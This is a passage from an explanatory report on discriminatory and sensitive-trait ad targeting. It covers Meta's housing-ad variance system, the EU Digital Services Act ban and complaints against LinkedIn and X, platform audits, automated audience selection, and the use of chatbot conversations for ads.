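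The researchers also object to the terms of the settlement. The variance is based on the number of showings rather than the number of people reached, so an ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times can have a variance of zero. The targets also give every ad equal weight, however often it is shown. In a sample of nearly 33,000 political ads, the 19% shown most often accounted for 79% of all showings. If housing ads follow a similar pattern, Meta could meet the target for race while leaving most showings uncorrected. The researchers don't claim that Meta did this, but they recommend that the reviewer check.

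### Job and credit ads, and the end of the settlement

When the system started in January 2023, Meta said that it would extend it to job and credit ads over the following year, according to HousingWire's *Meta rolls out new system to address housing ad discrimination*. The settlement didn't require this, so no targets or outside reviews applied. Imana and colleagues ran the hair product ad under each declaration to compare the results:

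| Declared as | Black share of the audience |
|---|---|
| Housing | 43–44% |
| Job or credit | 55–60% |
| None of these | 60–65% |

The voluntary version made only a small difference, and the variance stayed above 10%. This result comes from a single ad run on three audiences, and Meta may have set looser targets for job and credit ads and been meeting them. It hasn't published any such targets, so outsiders can't tell.

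This comparison became more important in 2026, when the settlement was due to end. STL.News' *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*, which reproduces the government's announcement, gives the end date as June 27. Unless the parties extended the agreement, the court's jurisdiction ended on that date, as did Meta's duties to run the system, report to Guidehouse and clear new housing categories with the government. The Fair Housing Act still applies, and the government's promise not to sue over the same practices covered only the agreement's four years. If Meta has chosen to keep the system running, the job and credit results are a good reason for outsiders to keep testing it.

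### Harms that the variance can't measure

The Variance Reduction System counts who sees an ad, so it can detect unequal delivery whether the cause is a picture, a small budget or a proxy for race. But it measures only sex and estimated race, while the Fair Housing Act also protects religion, disability, national origin and families with children. Extending it to religion or disability would require Meta to estimate those traits too, and many users might object to that more than to unequal delivery. The targets also exclude ads shown fewer than 300 times, so they could miss a landlord advertising a single apartment.

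The system also uses the audience the advertiser chose as its baseline. ProPublica's 2016 ad would have passed. The Black, Hispanic and Asian-American users it excluded wouldn't have been part of the eligible audience, so an ad shown evenly to everyone else would have had a variance of zero. Housing ads therefore still need limits on targeting, and someone has to decide which category names are associated with a protected group.

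For the same reason, the system can't detect a hateful category. Suppose a recruiter aims an ad at the 2,274 people in the "Jew hater" category. If Facebook shows it to men and women, and to each race, exactly in proportion to their numbers in that group, the variance is zero. If Facebook shows it mostly to the men, the variance rises, and the system would show it to more of the women. Showing the ad evenly among these people doesn't reduce the harm, which comes from selling access to them at all.

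## The European Union's ban on targeting by sensitive traits

The American housing settlements limited the targeting options advertisers could choose and later made Meta correct who saw the ads, but only for a few kinds of ad. The European Union's Digital Services Act bars platforms from using sensitive traits to decide who sees an ad, whatever the ad is for. The Act began to apply to X, formerly Twitter, on August 28, 2023, according to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025). It took full effect for other platforms on February 17, 2024.

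### What Article 26(3) forbids

Article 26(3) of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) bans platforms from showing people ads "based on profiling" that uses "special categories of personal data". Both terms come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which defines profiling as automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their interests, health or behaviour. Facebook's software does this when it assigns someone an interest.

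The special categories in Article 9 of the GDPR include data revealing ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. They also include genetic data and biometric data used to identify someone.

The ban applies to selecting users, so a platform can still match an ad to the page it appears on. A Jewish choir, for example, may advertise next to an article about Judaism, but not to users whom the platform has labelled as interested in "Judaism". The GDPR lets companies process sensitive data with explicit consent. But the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, concluded in draft guidelines of September 2025 that the advertising ban applies even with that consent, according to Pinsent Masons' *'Rigid' guidelines impact online platform advertising*.

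A human reviewer may approve a category because its ordinary uses seem more important than the ways somebody could abuse it. The ban applies whatever the advertiser's purpose. A medical charity that looks for gay men through the label "Homosexuality" needs the same forbidden data as a person who wants to harass them. The platform also can't defend itself by showing that an employee approved the label. Because the ban concerns the data behind an ad, it covers keywords and group memberships as well as interests, including any that aren't yet on a blocklist.

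The platform still has to make the first decision about which categories reveal a sensitive trait, a question that split the Madrid panel on nearly half of the interests it judged. If the platform decides wrongly, a regulator can fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. This gives it a reason to remove doubtful categories, which it lacked when the worst outcome was bad press.

According to the DSA Observatory's *What does the DSA mean for online advertising and adtech?*, some members of the European Parliament wanted to ban all advertising based on profiling. They failed, but besides targeting by sensitive traits, the Act also bans profiling children for ads. The BBC's 2020 Twitter ad, aimed at people aged 13 to 24 with terms such as "anorexic", would probably break both bans today.

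### When an interest reveals a trait

Platforms rarely ask users about their sexual orientation or politics, so the reach of the ban depends on whether it covers traits that platforms infer. The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted Article 9 of the GDPR broadly in two rulings, though neither concerned the advertising ban.

The first, C-184/20, came from Lithuania. Heads of publicly funded bodies there had to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published the declarations online, with the names of spouses and partners. One head objected. In August 2022 the court ruled that publishing a partner's name counts as processing sensitive data, because a reader can deduce the person's sexual orientation from it. Data can therefore count as sensitive even when it reveals a sensitive trait only indirectly.

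The second, C-252/21, arose from a German order that restricted how Meta combined Facebook accounts with data from other websites. In July 2023 the court ruled that Meta processes sensitive data when it links a user to website or app visits that reveal a protected trait. It doesn't matter whether the information is correct, or whether Meta was trying to obtain it. The court left national judges to decide whether particular data reveals a trait.

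This ruling undermines Meta's usual defence that an interest reflects what people click on rather than who they are. If a label such as "Homosexuality" reveals an orientation, it is sensitive even when Meta has attached it to the wrong person.

The interest "RuPaul's Drag Race" is a much harder case. Suppose, with invented numbers, that gay and bisexual men make up 5% of a platform's users and 25% of the users with this label. Someone with the label is then five times as likely as the average user to be a gay or bisexual man, but guessing that they are would still be wrong three times out of four. In the Lithuanian case, by contrast, the partner's name was usually enough to infer a person's sexual orientation.

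Meta could argue that a television programme with a large mixed audience reveals nothing about any one viewer. It could add that many ordinary interests are more common in one ethnic or religious group than in another, so a ban that counted every statistical link would cover a large part of its targeting categories. A critic could reply that SMASH Labs recruited gay and bisexual men with this label and found that it worked about as well as the explicit ones. On this view, allowing a category that can substitute for a forbidden one defeats the purpose of the ban.

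The court hasn't said how probable an inference must be before data counts as revealing a sensitive trait. In a later case, C-21/23, it accepted that an online order for medicines sold only in pharmacies reveals health data even though the customer may be buying them for someone else, so it doesn't require certainty. A broadcaster that advertises the next season to fans of the programme is probably safe, but an advertiser that combines the programme with "World AIDS Day" probably isn't, because the combination makes the inference much stronger. No EU court appears to have ruled on Article 26(3) yet, so platforms have to guess which targeting it prohibits.

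### LinkedIn's groups

The first public test of the ban concerned LinkedIn, where advertisers could target members of professional groups. On February 26, 2024, European Digital Rights (EDRi), Global Witness, Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte and Bits of Freedom complained to the European Commission, the EU's executive, which supervises the largest platforms (EDRi, *Civil society complaint raises concern that LinkedIn is violating DSA*).

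According to EDRi's *Privacy win*, the complainants had bought an innocuous ad and aimed it at groups including "Breast Cancer Survivors", "Jewish Professional Networking Group" and "Groen Links", the name of a Dutch green party. They also switched on audience expansion, which LinkedIn said would show the ad to people with attributes similar to those of the chosen audience. This strengthened the complaint, because LinkedIn would find it harder to deny profiling when software searches for people who resemble breast cancer survivors than when an advertiser selects people who joined a group themselves.

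On March 14 the Commission asked LinkedIn to explain by April 5 how it complied with the ban, according to a copy of the announcement at IEU Monitoring (2024). By June 7, LinkedIn had announced that advertisers could no longer use group membership to build an audience in Europe. Its vice president Patrick Corrigan said the company wanted to "prevent any misconception" that advertisers could indirectly target European members by sensitive data, according to Business Reporter's *LinkedIn disables tool for targeted ads to comply with EU tech rules*.

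The matter ended after 102 days without a fine. LinkedIn removed all groups from its ad-targeting options, not just those the complainants had named. Users write the names of groups, so a deleted name could soon have returned in another form, much as hateful terms kept turning up in Facebook's profile fields in 2017. The change also meant that advertisers could no longer target harmless groups, such as one for accountants.

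Bits of Freedom's *LinkedIn restricts ad targeting after our complaint* (2024) announced that LinkedIn had ended targeting based on sensitive personal data. LinkedIn's own statement covered only targeting by group membership. It did not cover job titles, although a title such as "rabbi" reveals at least as much about a person's religion as membership of a networking group does.

The Commission never decided whether LinkedIn had broken the law. It had said only that the practice, if confirmed, could have been a breach. Its list of enforcement actions, updated on November 6, 2026, shows nothing about LinkedIn after June 7, 2024, when Commissioner Thierry Breton welcomed the change. Other platforms therefore learned that the Commission would ask questions about group targeting, but not which group targeting the law prohibits.

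EDRi points out that LinkedIn kept group targeting for users outside the European Economic Area, and that the ban doesn't apply to data brokers or to ads that Google places on other companies' websites. It adds that platforms may still use location, purchases and browsing history. This last point is too pessimistic if the court's reasoning applies to advertising, since repeated visits to a mosque or a cancer clinic could reveal a protected trait. The GDPR also covers cases that the ban doesn't. The Irish Data Protection Commission separately fined LinkedIn €310 million under that law over how it analysed users' behaviour for advertising.

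### The keywords advertisers used on X

On July 14, 2025, nine organisations, including EDRi and the research group AI Forensics, complained that X was breaking Article 26(3). According to CADE's *Civil society groups file DSA complaint against X*, they filed the complaint with the national regulators in France, Germany and the Netherlands and called on the Commission to investigate.

Newswav's *Elon Musk's X hit with EU complaint over use of personal data* quotes two of the examples. The oil company TotalEnergies ran ads that excluded users who had engaged with keywords related to ecologist politicians. McDonald's excluded users who had engaged with keywords related to antidepressants, suicide and its own trade union.

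Both companies used the keywords to exclude people from an audience. The ban probably covers this, because X presented the ad to everyone else and picked them partly by checking who had shown an interest in certain politicians or in a union. The wording would be clearer if it mentioned exclusion, since one could argue that X didn't present the ad to the users it excluded.

McDonald's may have had a good reason for part of its list, such as not wanting to show burger ads to people who have been reading about suicide. It is harder to think of a good reason for excluding people interested in its trade union. The *Joint Statement against X's Sensitive Ads Targeting* (2025), from the digital rights organisation Center for Democracy and Technology, holds that such targeting is incompatible with the Act regardless of intent. The text of Article 26(3) supports this, since it contains no exception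 for good motives.

No result of the complaint has been published. The Commission's list doesn't mention it, and the investigation of X that the Commission announced in January 2026 concerns the chatbot Grok and the software that recommends posts.

### What the public ad repository shows

AI Forensics found these ads without buying any. Article 39 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to publish a repository of their ads. For each ad, they must show its content, who paid for it, when it ran and how many people it reached. They must also show the main parameters the advertiser used to target particular groups, including any used to exclude people. Facebook's public ad library didn't disclose targeting when The Markup investigated the "pseudoscience" category in 2020. Each ad must stay in the repository until a year after it was last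 shown.

Outsiders can therefore see how real advertisers target their ads, which a test purchase can't show. ProPublica proved in 2017 that advertisers could target "Jew hater", but only Facebook knew whether any others had. A repository can't replace test purchases, though, because it omits categories that nobody has bought and doesn't distinguish proxies for sensitive traits from other interests. For example, an entry that lists "Sugar substitute" doesn't show whether the advertiser wanted to reach dieters or diabetics.

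X's repository also had serious faults. On December 5, 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches of the Act, including one of Article 39. This was the first non-compliance decision under the Act (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). The Commission concluded that the repository wasn't properly searchable or reliable and that researchers couldn't use an API, which lets software retrieve data in bulk, to access it. According to Tech Policy Press' *What the EU's X decision reveals about how the DSA is enforced*, the repository contained only 58% of the ads shown to a sample of French users, and ads disappeared from it when somebody deleted the post.

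If that figure is typical, AI Forensics could have missed about two ads in five. Its examples would still show what X allowed, but they would be a poor basis for estimating how common such targeting was. Finding no suspicious ads from a company would also be weak evidence that it had placed none.

X challenged the decision in court on February 16, 2026, according to the Official Journal of the EU's *Case T-120/26* (2026). It also proposed a plan for repairs, which the Commission accepted in July. According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), X promised better search, faster responses, more information about each ad and an API. It had six months to deliver them, until January 2027, and an outside audit will follow. The Board for Digital Services, made up of the national regulators, had called the plan insufficient, mainly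 because of its audit measures, but the Commission accepted it after clarifying several points that X had to consider.

TikTok avoided a fine over similar problems by making binding commitments, which the Commission accepted the same day it fined X. The commitments include showing the full ad with its links and updating the repository faster, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts TikTok's commitments on advertising transparency under the Digital Services Act*.

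### What the yearly audits found

Article 37 requires the same large platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor can see how a platform sorts its categories internally, which outsiders can't. The auditor gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" on each obligation, and the platform has to publish the report.

*Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026), by the accounting firm KPMG, compares the 2025 reports on 23 services. About 84% of the opinions on Article 26(3) appear to have been positive, and the rest positive with comments. The comments mostly concerned general IT controls, the basic safeguards around a company's systems, such as rules on who may change them. KPMG adds that many platforms lacked robust procedures for reviewing how they processed sensitive data.

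That weakness matters a great deal for this ban, because a platform can't keep sensitive data out of its targeting unless it knows which of its labels contain any. Without such a procedure, it is hard to see how an auditor could be confident of compliance unless he had examined the categories. KPMG mentions no auditor who had specialists check a sample of categories, and it found that the reports were inconsistent in disclosing how the auditors had tested each obligation.

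X's audit is the best reason for caution about relying on these audits. According to KPMG, X's auditor gave no negative opinion on any obligation, including those in Articles 26(3) and 39. In July 2025, towards the end of the audit year, the nine organisations published their evidence of ads that used political and health keywords. Five months later the Commission fined X over its ad repository. X had cited an independent audit in its defence, but the Commission addressed that argument in its decision and still found a breach.

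The overall audit opinions are even less informative about targeting. X received a negative opinion only because so many Commission investigations were under way, and the auditors of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion for the same reason. LinkedIn was among the 19 services with a negative overall opinion, but a service can receive one for a failure unrelated to ads, such as replying late to complaints.

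Audits and complaints also test different things. An auditor checks whether the company has a working system for obeying the rule, but such a system can still fail in particular cases. The complainants against LinkedIn and X looked for these failures and found them with far less access than an auditor has, by aiming ads at revealing groups or searching for revealing words.

### Enforcement by November 2026

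The Commission had fined three companies under the Act by then: X, the shopping site Temu (€200 million) and its rival AliExpress (€550 million). It labels none of its published enforcement entries as an Article 26(3) case. More than three years after the ban began to apply to the largest platforms, the only visible result of its enforcement is LinkedIn's voluntary change.

Platforms may have removed other categories without announcing it, so the lack of fines doesn't prove that the ban has failed. The GDPR is a discouraging precedent, however, because the share of EU Facebook users assigned a sensitive interest barely fell after it took effect. Nobody appears to have published an equivalent measurement for Article 26(3).

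The Commission is due to review the Digital Services Act in 2027, according to a timeline in Slaughter and May's *Digital Regulation Essentials*. A change to the GDPR could alter the ban sooner, because Article 26(3) of the Act uses the list of sensitive data in Article 9 of the GDPR. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package. If lawmakers limited Article 9 to data that reveals a trait directly, platforms could safely sell "RuPaul's Drag Race" as a targeting category even if the Act stayed the same.

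### Hateful categories under the ban

Article 26(3) was written to protect people from the misuse of their data, not to protect the public from extremists. It therefore does not prohibit a hateful category that reveals no protected trait. But many hateful categories do reveal one, because the law protects political opinions even when they are hateful.

| Category | Trait it may reveal | Does the ban cover it? |
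|---|---|---|
| "Nazi Party" as employer | political opinion | probably |
| "White genocide conspiracy theory" | political opinion | probably |
| "Skrewdriver" | political opinion, by inference | unclear |
| "Josef Mengele" | little, since many people study the war | probably not |
| "Pseudoscience" | perhaps none | probably not |

The answers in the table are judgements, since no regulator has ruled on these examples. The ban arguably covers "white genocide conspiracy theory" because believing in a plot to exterminate the white race is plainly a political opinion. Meta could reply that the category also contained reporters and anti-racist campaigners, but under the reasoning in C-252/21, a label is still sensitive if it is wrong about some of the people who have it. Many of the campaigners had also revealed a political opinion, though the opposite one. Meta's better argument would be that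 interest in a much-discussed theory shows only that someone follows the news. The ban probably doesn't cover "Josef Mengele" for the same reason.

If the ban covers the category, it also stops an anti-racist charity from using the category to answer the theory, and even a vetted charity can't get an exemption. The ban would not have protected most of the 2018 audience, because the Act applies to users in the EU and most of that audience was in Africa and Asia.

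## Meta's automated audience selection, which leaves few named categories to review

The European Union's ban is easiest to enforce against a category with a revealing name, such as LinkedIn's group for breast cancer survivors. Meta now encourages advertisers to let software choose the audience. The software predicts how each person will respond to a particular ad, and the resulting audience has no name that a reviewer could reject.

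### Limits and suggestions

Meta calls the automated option Advantage+ audience and turns it on by default when the sailing school's owner creates a new campaign. She can still enter most of her old choices, but the software may show her ads to people outside many of them. The table combines Meta's developer documentation with Jon Loomer's *How Advantage+ Audience Works*.

| Setting | What it does with Advantage+ audience on |
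|---|---|
| Location and language | limits who can see the ad |
| Minimum age | limits who can see the ad, but can't go above 25 |
| Maximum age | stays at 65, whatever the advertiser wants |
| Custom audiences to exclude | limits who can see the ad |
| Custom and lookalike audiences to include | suggestion |
| Age range, such as 25 to 35 | suggestion |
| Gender | suggestion |
| Interests and other named categories | suggestion |

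Suppose the owner asks for women aged 25 to 35 who are interested in sailing. According to Loomer, Meta's system prioritizes people who match and then widens the search. A man of 60 without the sailing label may therefore see her ad.

She can switch Advantage+ audience off, but Loomer reports that Meta still treats interests as suggestions for most of the results an advertiser can ask it to maximise, including sales leads. Meta's *Advantage custom audience* describes a similar default that lets Meta show an ad to people who aren't on the advertiser's uploaded list.

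The named categories still exist in 2026, so somebody still has to review them.

### How the software finds viewers

An advertiser using a stored category selects a group of people to see an ad, whereas Andromeda, a system Meta described in December 2024, selects ads for one person at a time. It narrows tens of millions of ads to a few thousand candidates, which larger models then rank by their predicted value to the person and the advertiser.

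In the last step, Meta holds an auction each time a person is about to see an ad (*Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, 2025). An ad's audience is the people whose auctions it wins. Meta can count them afterwards, but nobody has a list of them to approve before the ad runs.

To search so many ads quickly, Andromeda represents each ad as an embedding, a list of numbers that a model can compare with others. It arranges the ads in an index with several layers and searches only the most promising branches. Each branch of the category tree in Facebook's 2011 patent filing had a name from an encyclopaedia, but Meta trains Andromeda's index together with the model that searches it, so a branch can group ads in whatever way improves the predictions. Some branches may correspond to a subject like boats, while others may not correspond to anything a person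 could easily name.

The models' inputs have changed too. Meta (2024) explains that its older ad models relied on thousands of signals that engineers designed by hand, and that it was moving to models that learn from sequences of events. A hand-designed signal might be the number of sports ads a person clicked on last month. A sequence records what the person did and in what order, and the model learns which patterns matter. Meta hasn't disclosed whether stored interests such as "sailing" are still among the inputs.

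Advertisers have a financial reason to accept automated audience selection. Loomer quotes Meta's claims that Advantage+ audience cuts the cost of a catalogue sale by 13% and of a website conversion by 7%. These are Meta's own figures, but even a saving of a few per cent would matter to a shop that spends heavily on ads.

The content of an ad now partly determines who sees it, a choice advertisers used to make from a menu of targeting categories. Jon Loomer's *Meta Andromeda* quotes a Meta post from April 2025 on the shift "from niche targeting to creative diversification", which means making many versions of an ad and letting the system find viewers for each. Ali and colleagues had already shown in 2019 that a picture visible only to software could change the share of men in an ad's audience.

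### A harmful audience without a label

A recruiter could use this effect without selecting any interests. Suppose he advertises a free online lecture on Norse history, illustrated with a symbol that members of his movement recognise. The numbers that follow are invented.

A million adults fall within the recruiter's limits, and 10,000 of them, or 1%, sympathise with the movement. Sympathisers click on the ad 10% of the time and everyone else 0.5%. About 20,000 of the million have a similar history of clicks on certain clothing ads and concert videos, and 6,000 of these are sympathisers. The system first shows the ad 10,000 times at random to collect data on who responds. The recruiter bids $5 per click, the ad's quality score is 0.03, and the strongest rival ad has a total value of 0.15.

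| | People with the shared history | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 20,000 | 980,000 |
| Sympathisers among them | 6,000 (30%) | 4,000 (0.4%) |
| First showings | 200 | 9,800 |
| Clicks | 7 | 53 |
| Click rate | 3.5% | 0.54% |
| Total value in the auction | 0.205 | 0.057 |

The ad now beats its rival for the first group and loses for the second. If everyone in the first group sees it once, 30% of the viewers are sympathisers, and the recruiter has reached 60% of all sympathisers. Those sympathisers supply about 600 of the 670 clicks. The software has learned only that people with a certain history click on a certain ad, and nobody has labelled these people as anything.

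This audience could suit the recruiter better than the category "white genocide conspiracy theory" would have. Facebook's topic software tended to label a theory's critics along with its believers, while a model that learns from responses drops the critics who don't respond. Some critics may click in anger, but few would sign up for the lecture, so he could ask Meta to maximise sign-ups rather than clicks.

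A real system would find this harder than the system in the example. Seven clicks are weak evidence, though a model can also learn from similar ads it has shown before, and the symbol might be recognised in ad review. The example shows only that the method doesn't need a label. Outsiders can't currently determine whether Meta's system has ever gathered such an audience. In 2020 they couldn't settle the simpler question of who had chosen the "pseudoscience" category for the radiation-blocking hat, whose maker said that Facebook had chosen it, not his company.

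### Conversations with Meta AI

Since December 16, 2025, Meta has also used people's text and voice chats with its chatbot, Meta AI, to choose their ads. Meta (2025) reports that more than a billion people use the chatbot each month. In the company's example, someone who chats about hiking may see ads for hiking boots, just as if they had liked a hiking Page. Chats on WhatsApp affect a person's other accounts only if the person has linked WhatsApp to them.

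The only way to opt out is not to use Meta AI, according to Fortune (2025). Even that may not keep a person out of the data. Open Terms Archive, which tracks changes in companies' terms, notes in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* that Meta's revised privacy policy also covers what other people tell the chatbot about a user. It isn't clear whether Meta uses this information for ads.

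Meta says that it doesn't choose people's ads from what they tell the chatbot about their health, politics, religion or philosophy, sexual orientation, race or ethnicity, or trade union membership. The list closely follows Article 9 of the GDPR. Meta says this is the case "as always", but for years it sold access to people labelled "Homosexuality". The claim is hard to reconcile with that practice unless one accepts Meta's old distinction between an interest in a topic and a personal trait.

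The exclusion depends on how Meta decides what a conversation is about. Suppose a woman asks Meta AI for a sugar-free cake recipe, and a week later for a bag that keeps medicine cold on a long flight. She never mentions diabetes, but the two questions together suggest it, much as an interest in "Sugar substitute" did on the old menu. A filter that judges each conversation separately could let at least the first one through. Meta hasn't published how its filter works, and *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) also treats this as an open question. Participants in that study, who had asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health, worried that companies would use their messages for ads.

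Meta introduced the change in "most regions". The same study gives the exceptions as the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea.

Nobody outside Meta appears to have published a test of the exclusion. One could test it with simulated users, a method that *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of advertising and the profiling of minors on TikTok, describes in general terms. Researchers create accounts, have each one follow a script, and infer how the platform works from what it shows them. Here, one set of accounts might ask Meta AI about insulin, another about hiking, and a third about nothing in particular. If the hiking accounts don't receive more ads for boots than the third set, the test is too weak to detect any effect of the chats, and an absence of diabetes ads wouldn't show that the exclusion works. Such audits have mostly covered English-language use in Western countries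 and rather simple user profiles, so even a good result might not hold for chats in Hindi or Portuguese.

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on February 9, 2026, and also chooses them partly based on conversations. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, the selection uses the context and intent of the current chat, the ad's text and landing page, and the "context hints" and targeting selections that advertisers supply. If personalisation is on, OpenAI can also use past chats, stored memories and earlier responses to ads. Users can switch personalisation off and see the topics OpenAI has used.

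OpenAI says it shows no ads near sensitive topics, including personal health, mental health and politics. This rule restricts where ads appear, while Meta's restricts which conversations it uses for ads. A company could follow a rule like OpenAI's and still use a sensitive conversation to choose ads shown elsewhere. OpenAI doesn't specify on its help page whether a chat about depression on Monday can affect the ad beside a chat about holidays on Tuesday.

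### The automation of Meta's risk review

Meta has also been automating its internal approval process for product changes. Allyn and Bond (2025), in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*, reported for NPR that Meta would soon automate up to 90% of risk assessments. Previously, human assessors had to approve a new feature before it could reach users. Under the new process, the product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an "instant decision" that lists the risks and how to address them. The team itself then confirms that it has met the requirements.

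Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and auditing them, and that people would still handle novel and complex issues. But the internal documents NPR obtained showed that Meta was also considering automation for sensitive areas, including risks to young people and the spread of violent content and falsehoods.

Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, went further and told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta". He confirmed the questionnaire and the instant decision, but said that people write the rules in advance and a system applies them, for example by telling a team how its product must delete data. He and NPR therefore disagree partly about what counts as deciding, since a person has approved the rule but in most cases nobody in the risk department considers the particular product.

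Later events fit NPR's account better than Sherman's. In October 2025 Meta cut more than 100 jobs in its risk team. The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025), relaying The New York Times, quotes a memo by Michel Protti, the chief privacy officer for products, on moving from "bespoke, manual reviews" to a more automated process. In *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, Protti (2026) says he wants manual processes to be "the fallback". He describes a program that handles tens of thousands of reviews a year. In most cases AI does a first pass, while experts check its accuracy and concentrate on the hardest problems.

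None of these accounts mentions targeting categories, so they don't show that software now approves category names. They may be more relevant to the models that have replaced the categories. NPR lists "critical updates to Meta's algorithms" among the things that the new system would mostly approve. If that includes the ad models, Meta could change how it chooses audiences before an outside assessor at the company has looked at the change.

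Like category review, the questionnaire depends on the people doing it to recognize the risks. An engineer who hasn't thought of extremists can't mention them in her answers, just as a reviewer who had never heard of Skrewdriver had no reason to object to the name. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most engineers and product managers aren't privacy experts and that the company doesn't mainly judge them on privacy. He said some earlier self-assessments became box-checking exercises that missed significant risks. EPIC argues that assessing a product requires knowing who will use it and whom it will affect, as well as how it works.

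Sherman's side has a point about consistency, because automation applies a written rule about deleting data as strictly to the thousandth product as to the first, and a tired person may not. But automation suits risks that somebody has already identified, and nobody at Facebook had thought about most of the categories that embarrassed it. European users may notice less of the change, since an internal announcement left decisions about products and data in the European Union with Meta's Irish headquarters.

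### Nothing offensive to buy, and nothing to look up

In 2017 anyone with a credit card could target ads at the category "Jew hater". A defender of automated audiences can point out that when the model chooses the audience, advertisers have no such category to select and landlords have no list of ethnic interests to exclude. Someone who wants a harmful audience has to attract it with the ad's words and pictures, which ad review examines.

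That should deter casual abuse. It is less likely to stop a recruiter who knows which symbols his followers recognise, or who uploads a list of those followers as a suggestion. Ad review may not stop him either, since it approved all eight ads against the Rohingya that Global Witness submitted as a test.

One argument against automation is that it makes harmful targeting harder for outsiders to find. Outsiders found the harmful categories by typing a word into the ad tool or reading an explanation that named a category. They could then publish the name, often with an audience size and a receipt. They can't find a group that a model assembles for one ad by typing a word. The public repositories that European law requires wouldn't reveal the group either, because they list what the advertiser chose.

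The complaint about McDonald's ads on X depended on such a list, which included keywords about the company's trade union. If McDonald's had chosen no keywords, and a model had learned that people who read about the union rarely click on burger ads, many of the same people would not have been shown the ads, and AI Forensics would have found nothing in the repository.

This second argument is more convincing at present. The defence depends on the label being the harm, but a user with an eating disorder who keeps seeing ads for diet pills is no better off if Meta has no name for the group she is in. The label was also the main evidence outsiders had. Losing it would matter much less if Meta published something better, such as figures on who saw each ad.

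### What is still open to inspection

European auditors can ask about the data that goes into ad targeting, but their checks have so far focused on what advertisers choose or supply. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) describes how they checked compliance with the ban on sensitive data. At YouTube, they relied on an allowlist that offered advertisers no sensitive options. At Meta, the accounting firm EY noted that the "data controller", presumably the advertiser when a list is uploaded, was contractually responsible for the data in a campaign. Neither check would detect a model that infers an illness from harmless clicks.

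Reviewers also couldn't rule out bias by checking a full list of the model's inputs. After the 2019 housing settlement, Facebook's revised lookalike tool could no longer use age or gender, but Imana and colleagues cite an outside audit that still found demographic bias in the tool's audiences. The remaining inputs were evidently correlated with users' demographics.

Researchers can still run test ads using some of the older methods. Location is still a firm limit, so they can infer a viewer's race from the region, as Ali and colleagues did. They now have to switch off the setting that lets Meta go beyond an uploaded list. But most advertisers may leave it on, and the 2019 tests found a much smaller gap between ads when they targeted uploaded lists than when they targeted a whole country. Experiments limited to an uploaded list may therefore understate the gap between ordinary ads.

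Advertisers have their own reasons to want better measurement. When a company compares two versions of an ad on Meta, the delivery software may show them to different kinds of people, so the company can't tell whether the winning version was more persuasive or just had a more receptive audience. *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* addresses this problem.

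The make-up of the audience would be the most useful thing to check, but it is the hardest for outsiders to see. Meta has published targeting information for ads about elections, politics and social issues since May 2022, according to *Fifty Shades of Greenwashing* (2025). This information describes the audience an advertiser sought, which might be every adult in the United States for an ad that relied on Advantage+ audience. Meta identifies ads on these topics partly through advertisers' declarations, so undeclared ads could be missing from the data.

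Researchers could instead recruit volunteers who answer questions about their views and share the ads they receive. In the invented population of a million, a panel of 1,000 would include about ten sympathisers. About 20 members would see the recruiter's ad, and six of them would be sympathisers, a far higher share than in the panel as a whole. But in a country of 300 million, an ad shown to 20,000 people would probably reach nobody on a panel of that size.

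Meta doesn't have this difficulty, because it knows who saw every ad. It could compare the viewers with accounts that had belonged to extremist groups it has banned, using the measure that Speicher and colleagues proposed. In the example, 60% of sympathisers saw the ad and 1.4% of everyone else did, a ratio of about 42 to 1, which should be enough to flag the ad. But Meta would have to keep a record of suspected sympathisers, which would be sensitive data about their political opinions under European law. The Variance Reduction System needed estimates of race to make a similar comparison. *Into the Unknown* (2026) addresses the related problem of correcting skewed delivery when some demographic data is missing.
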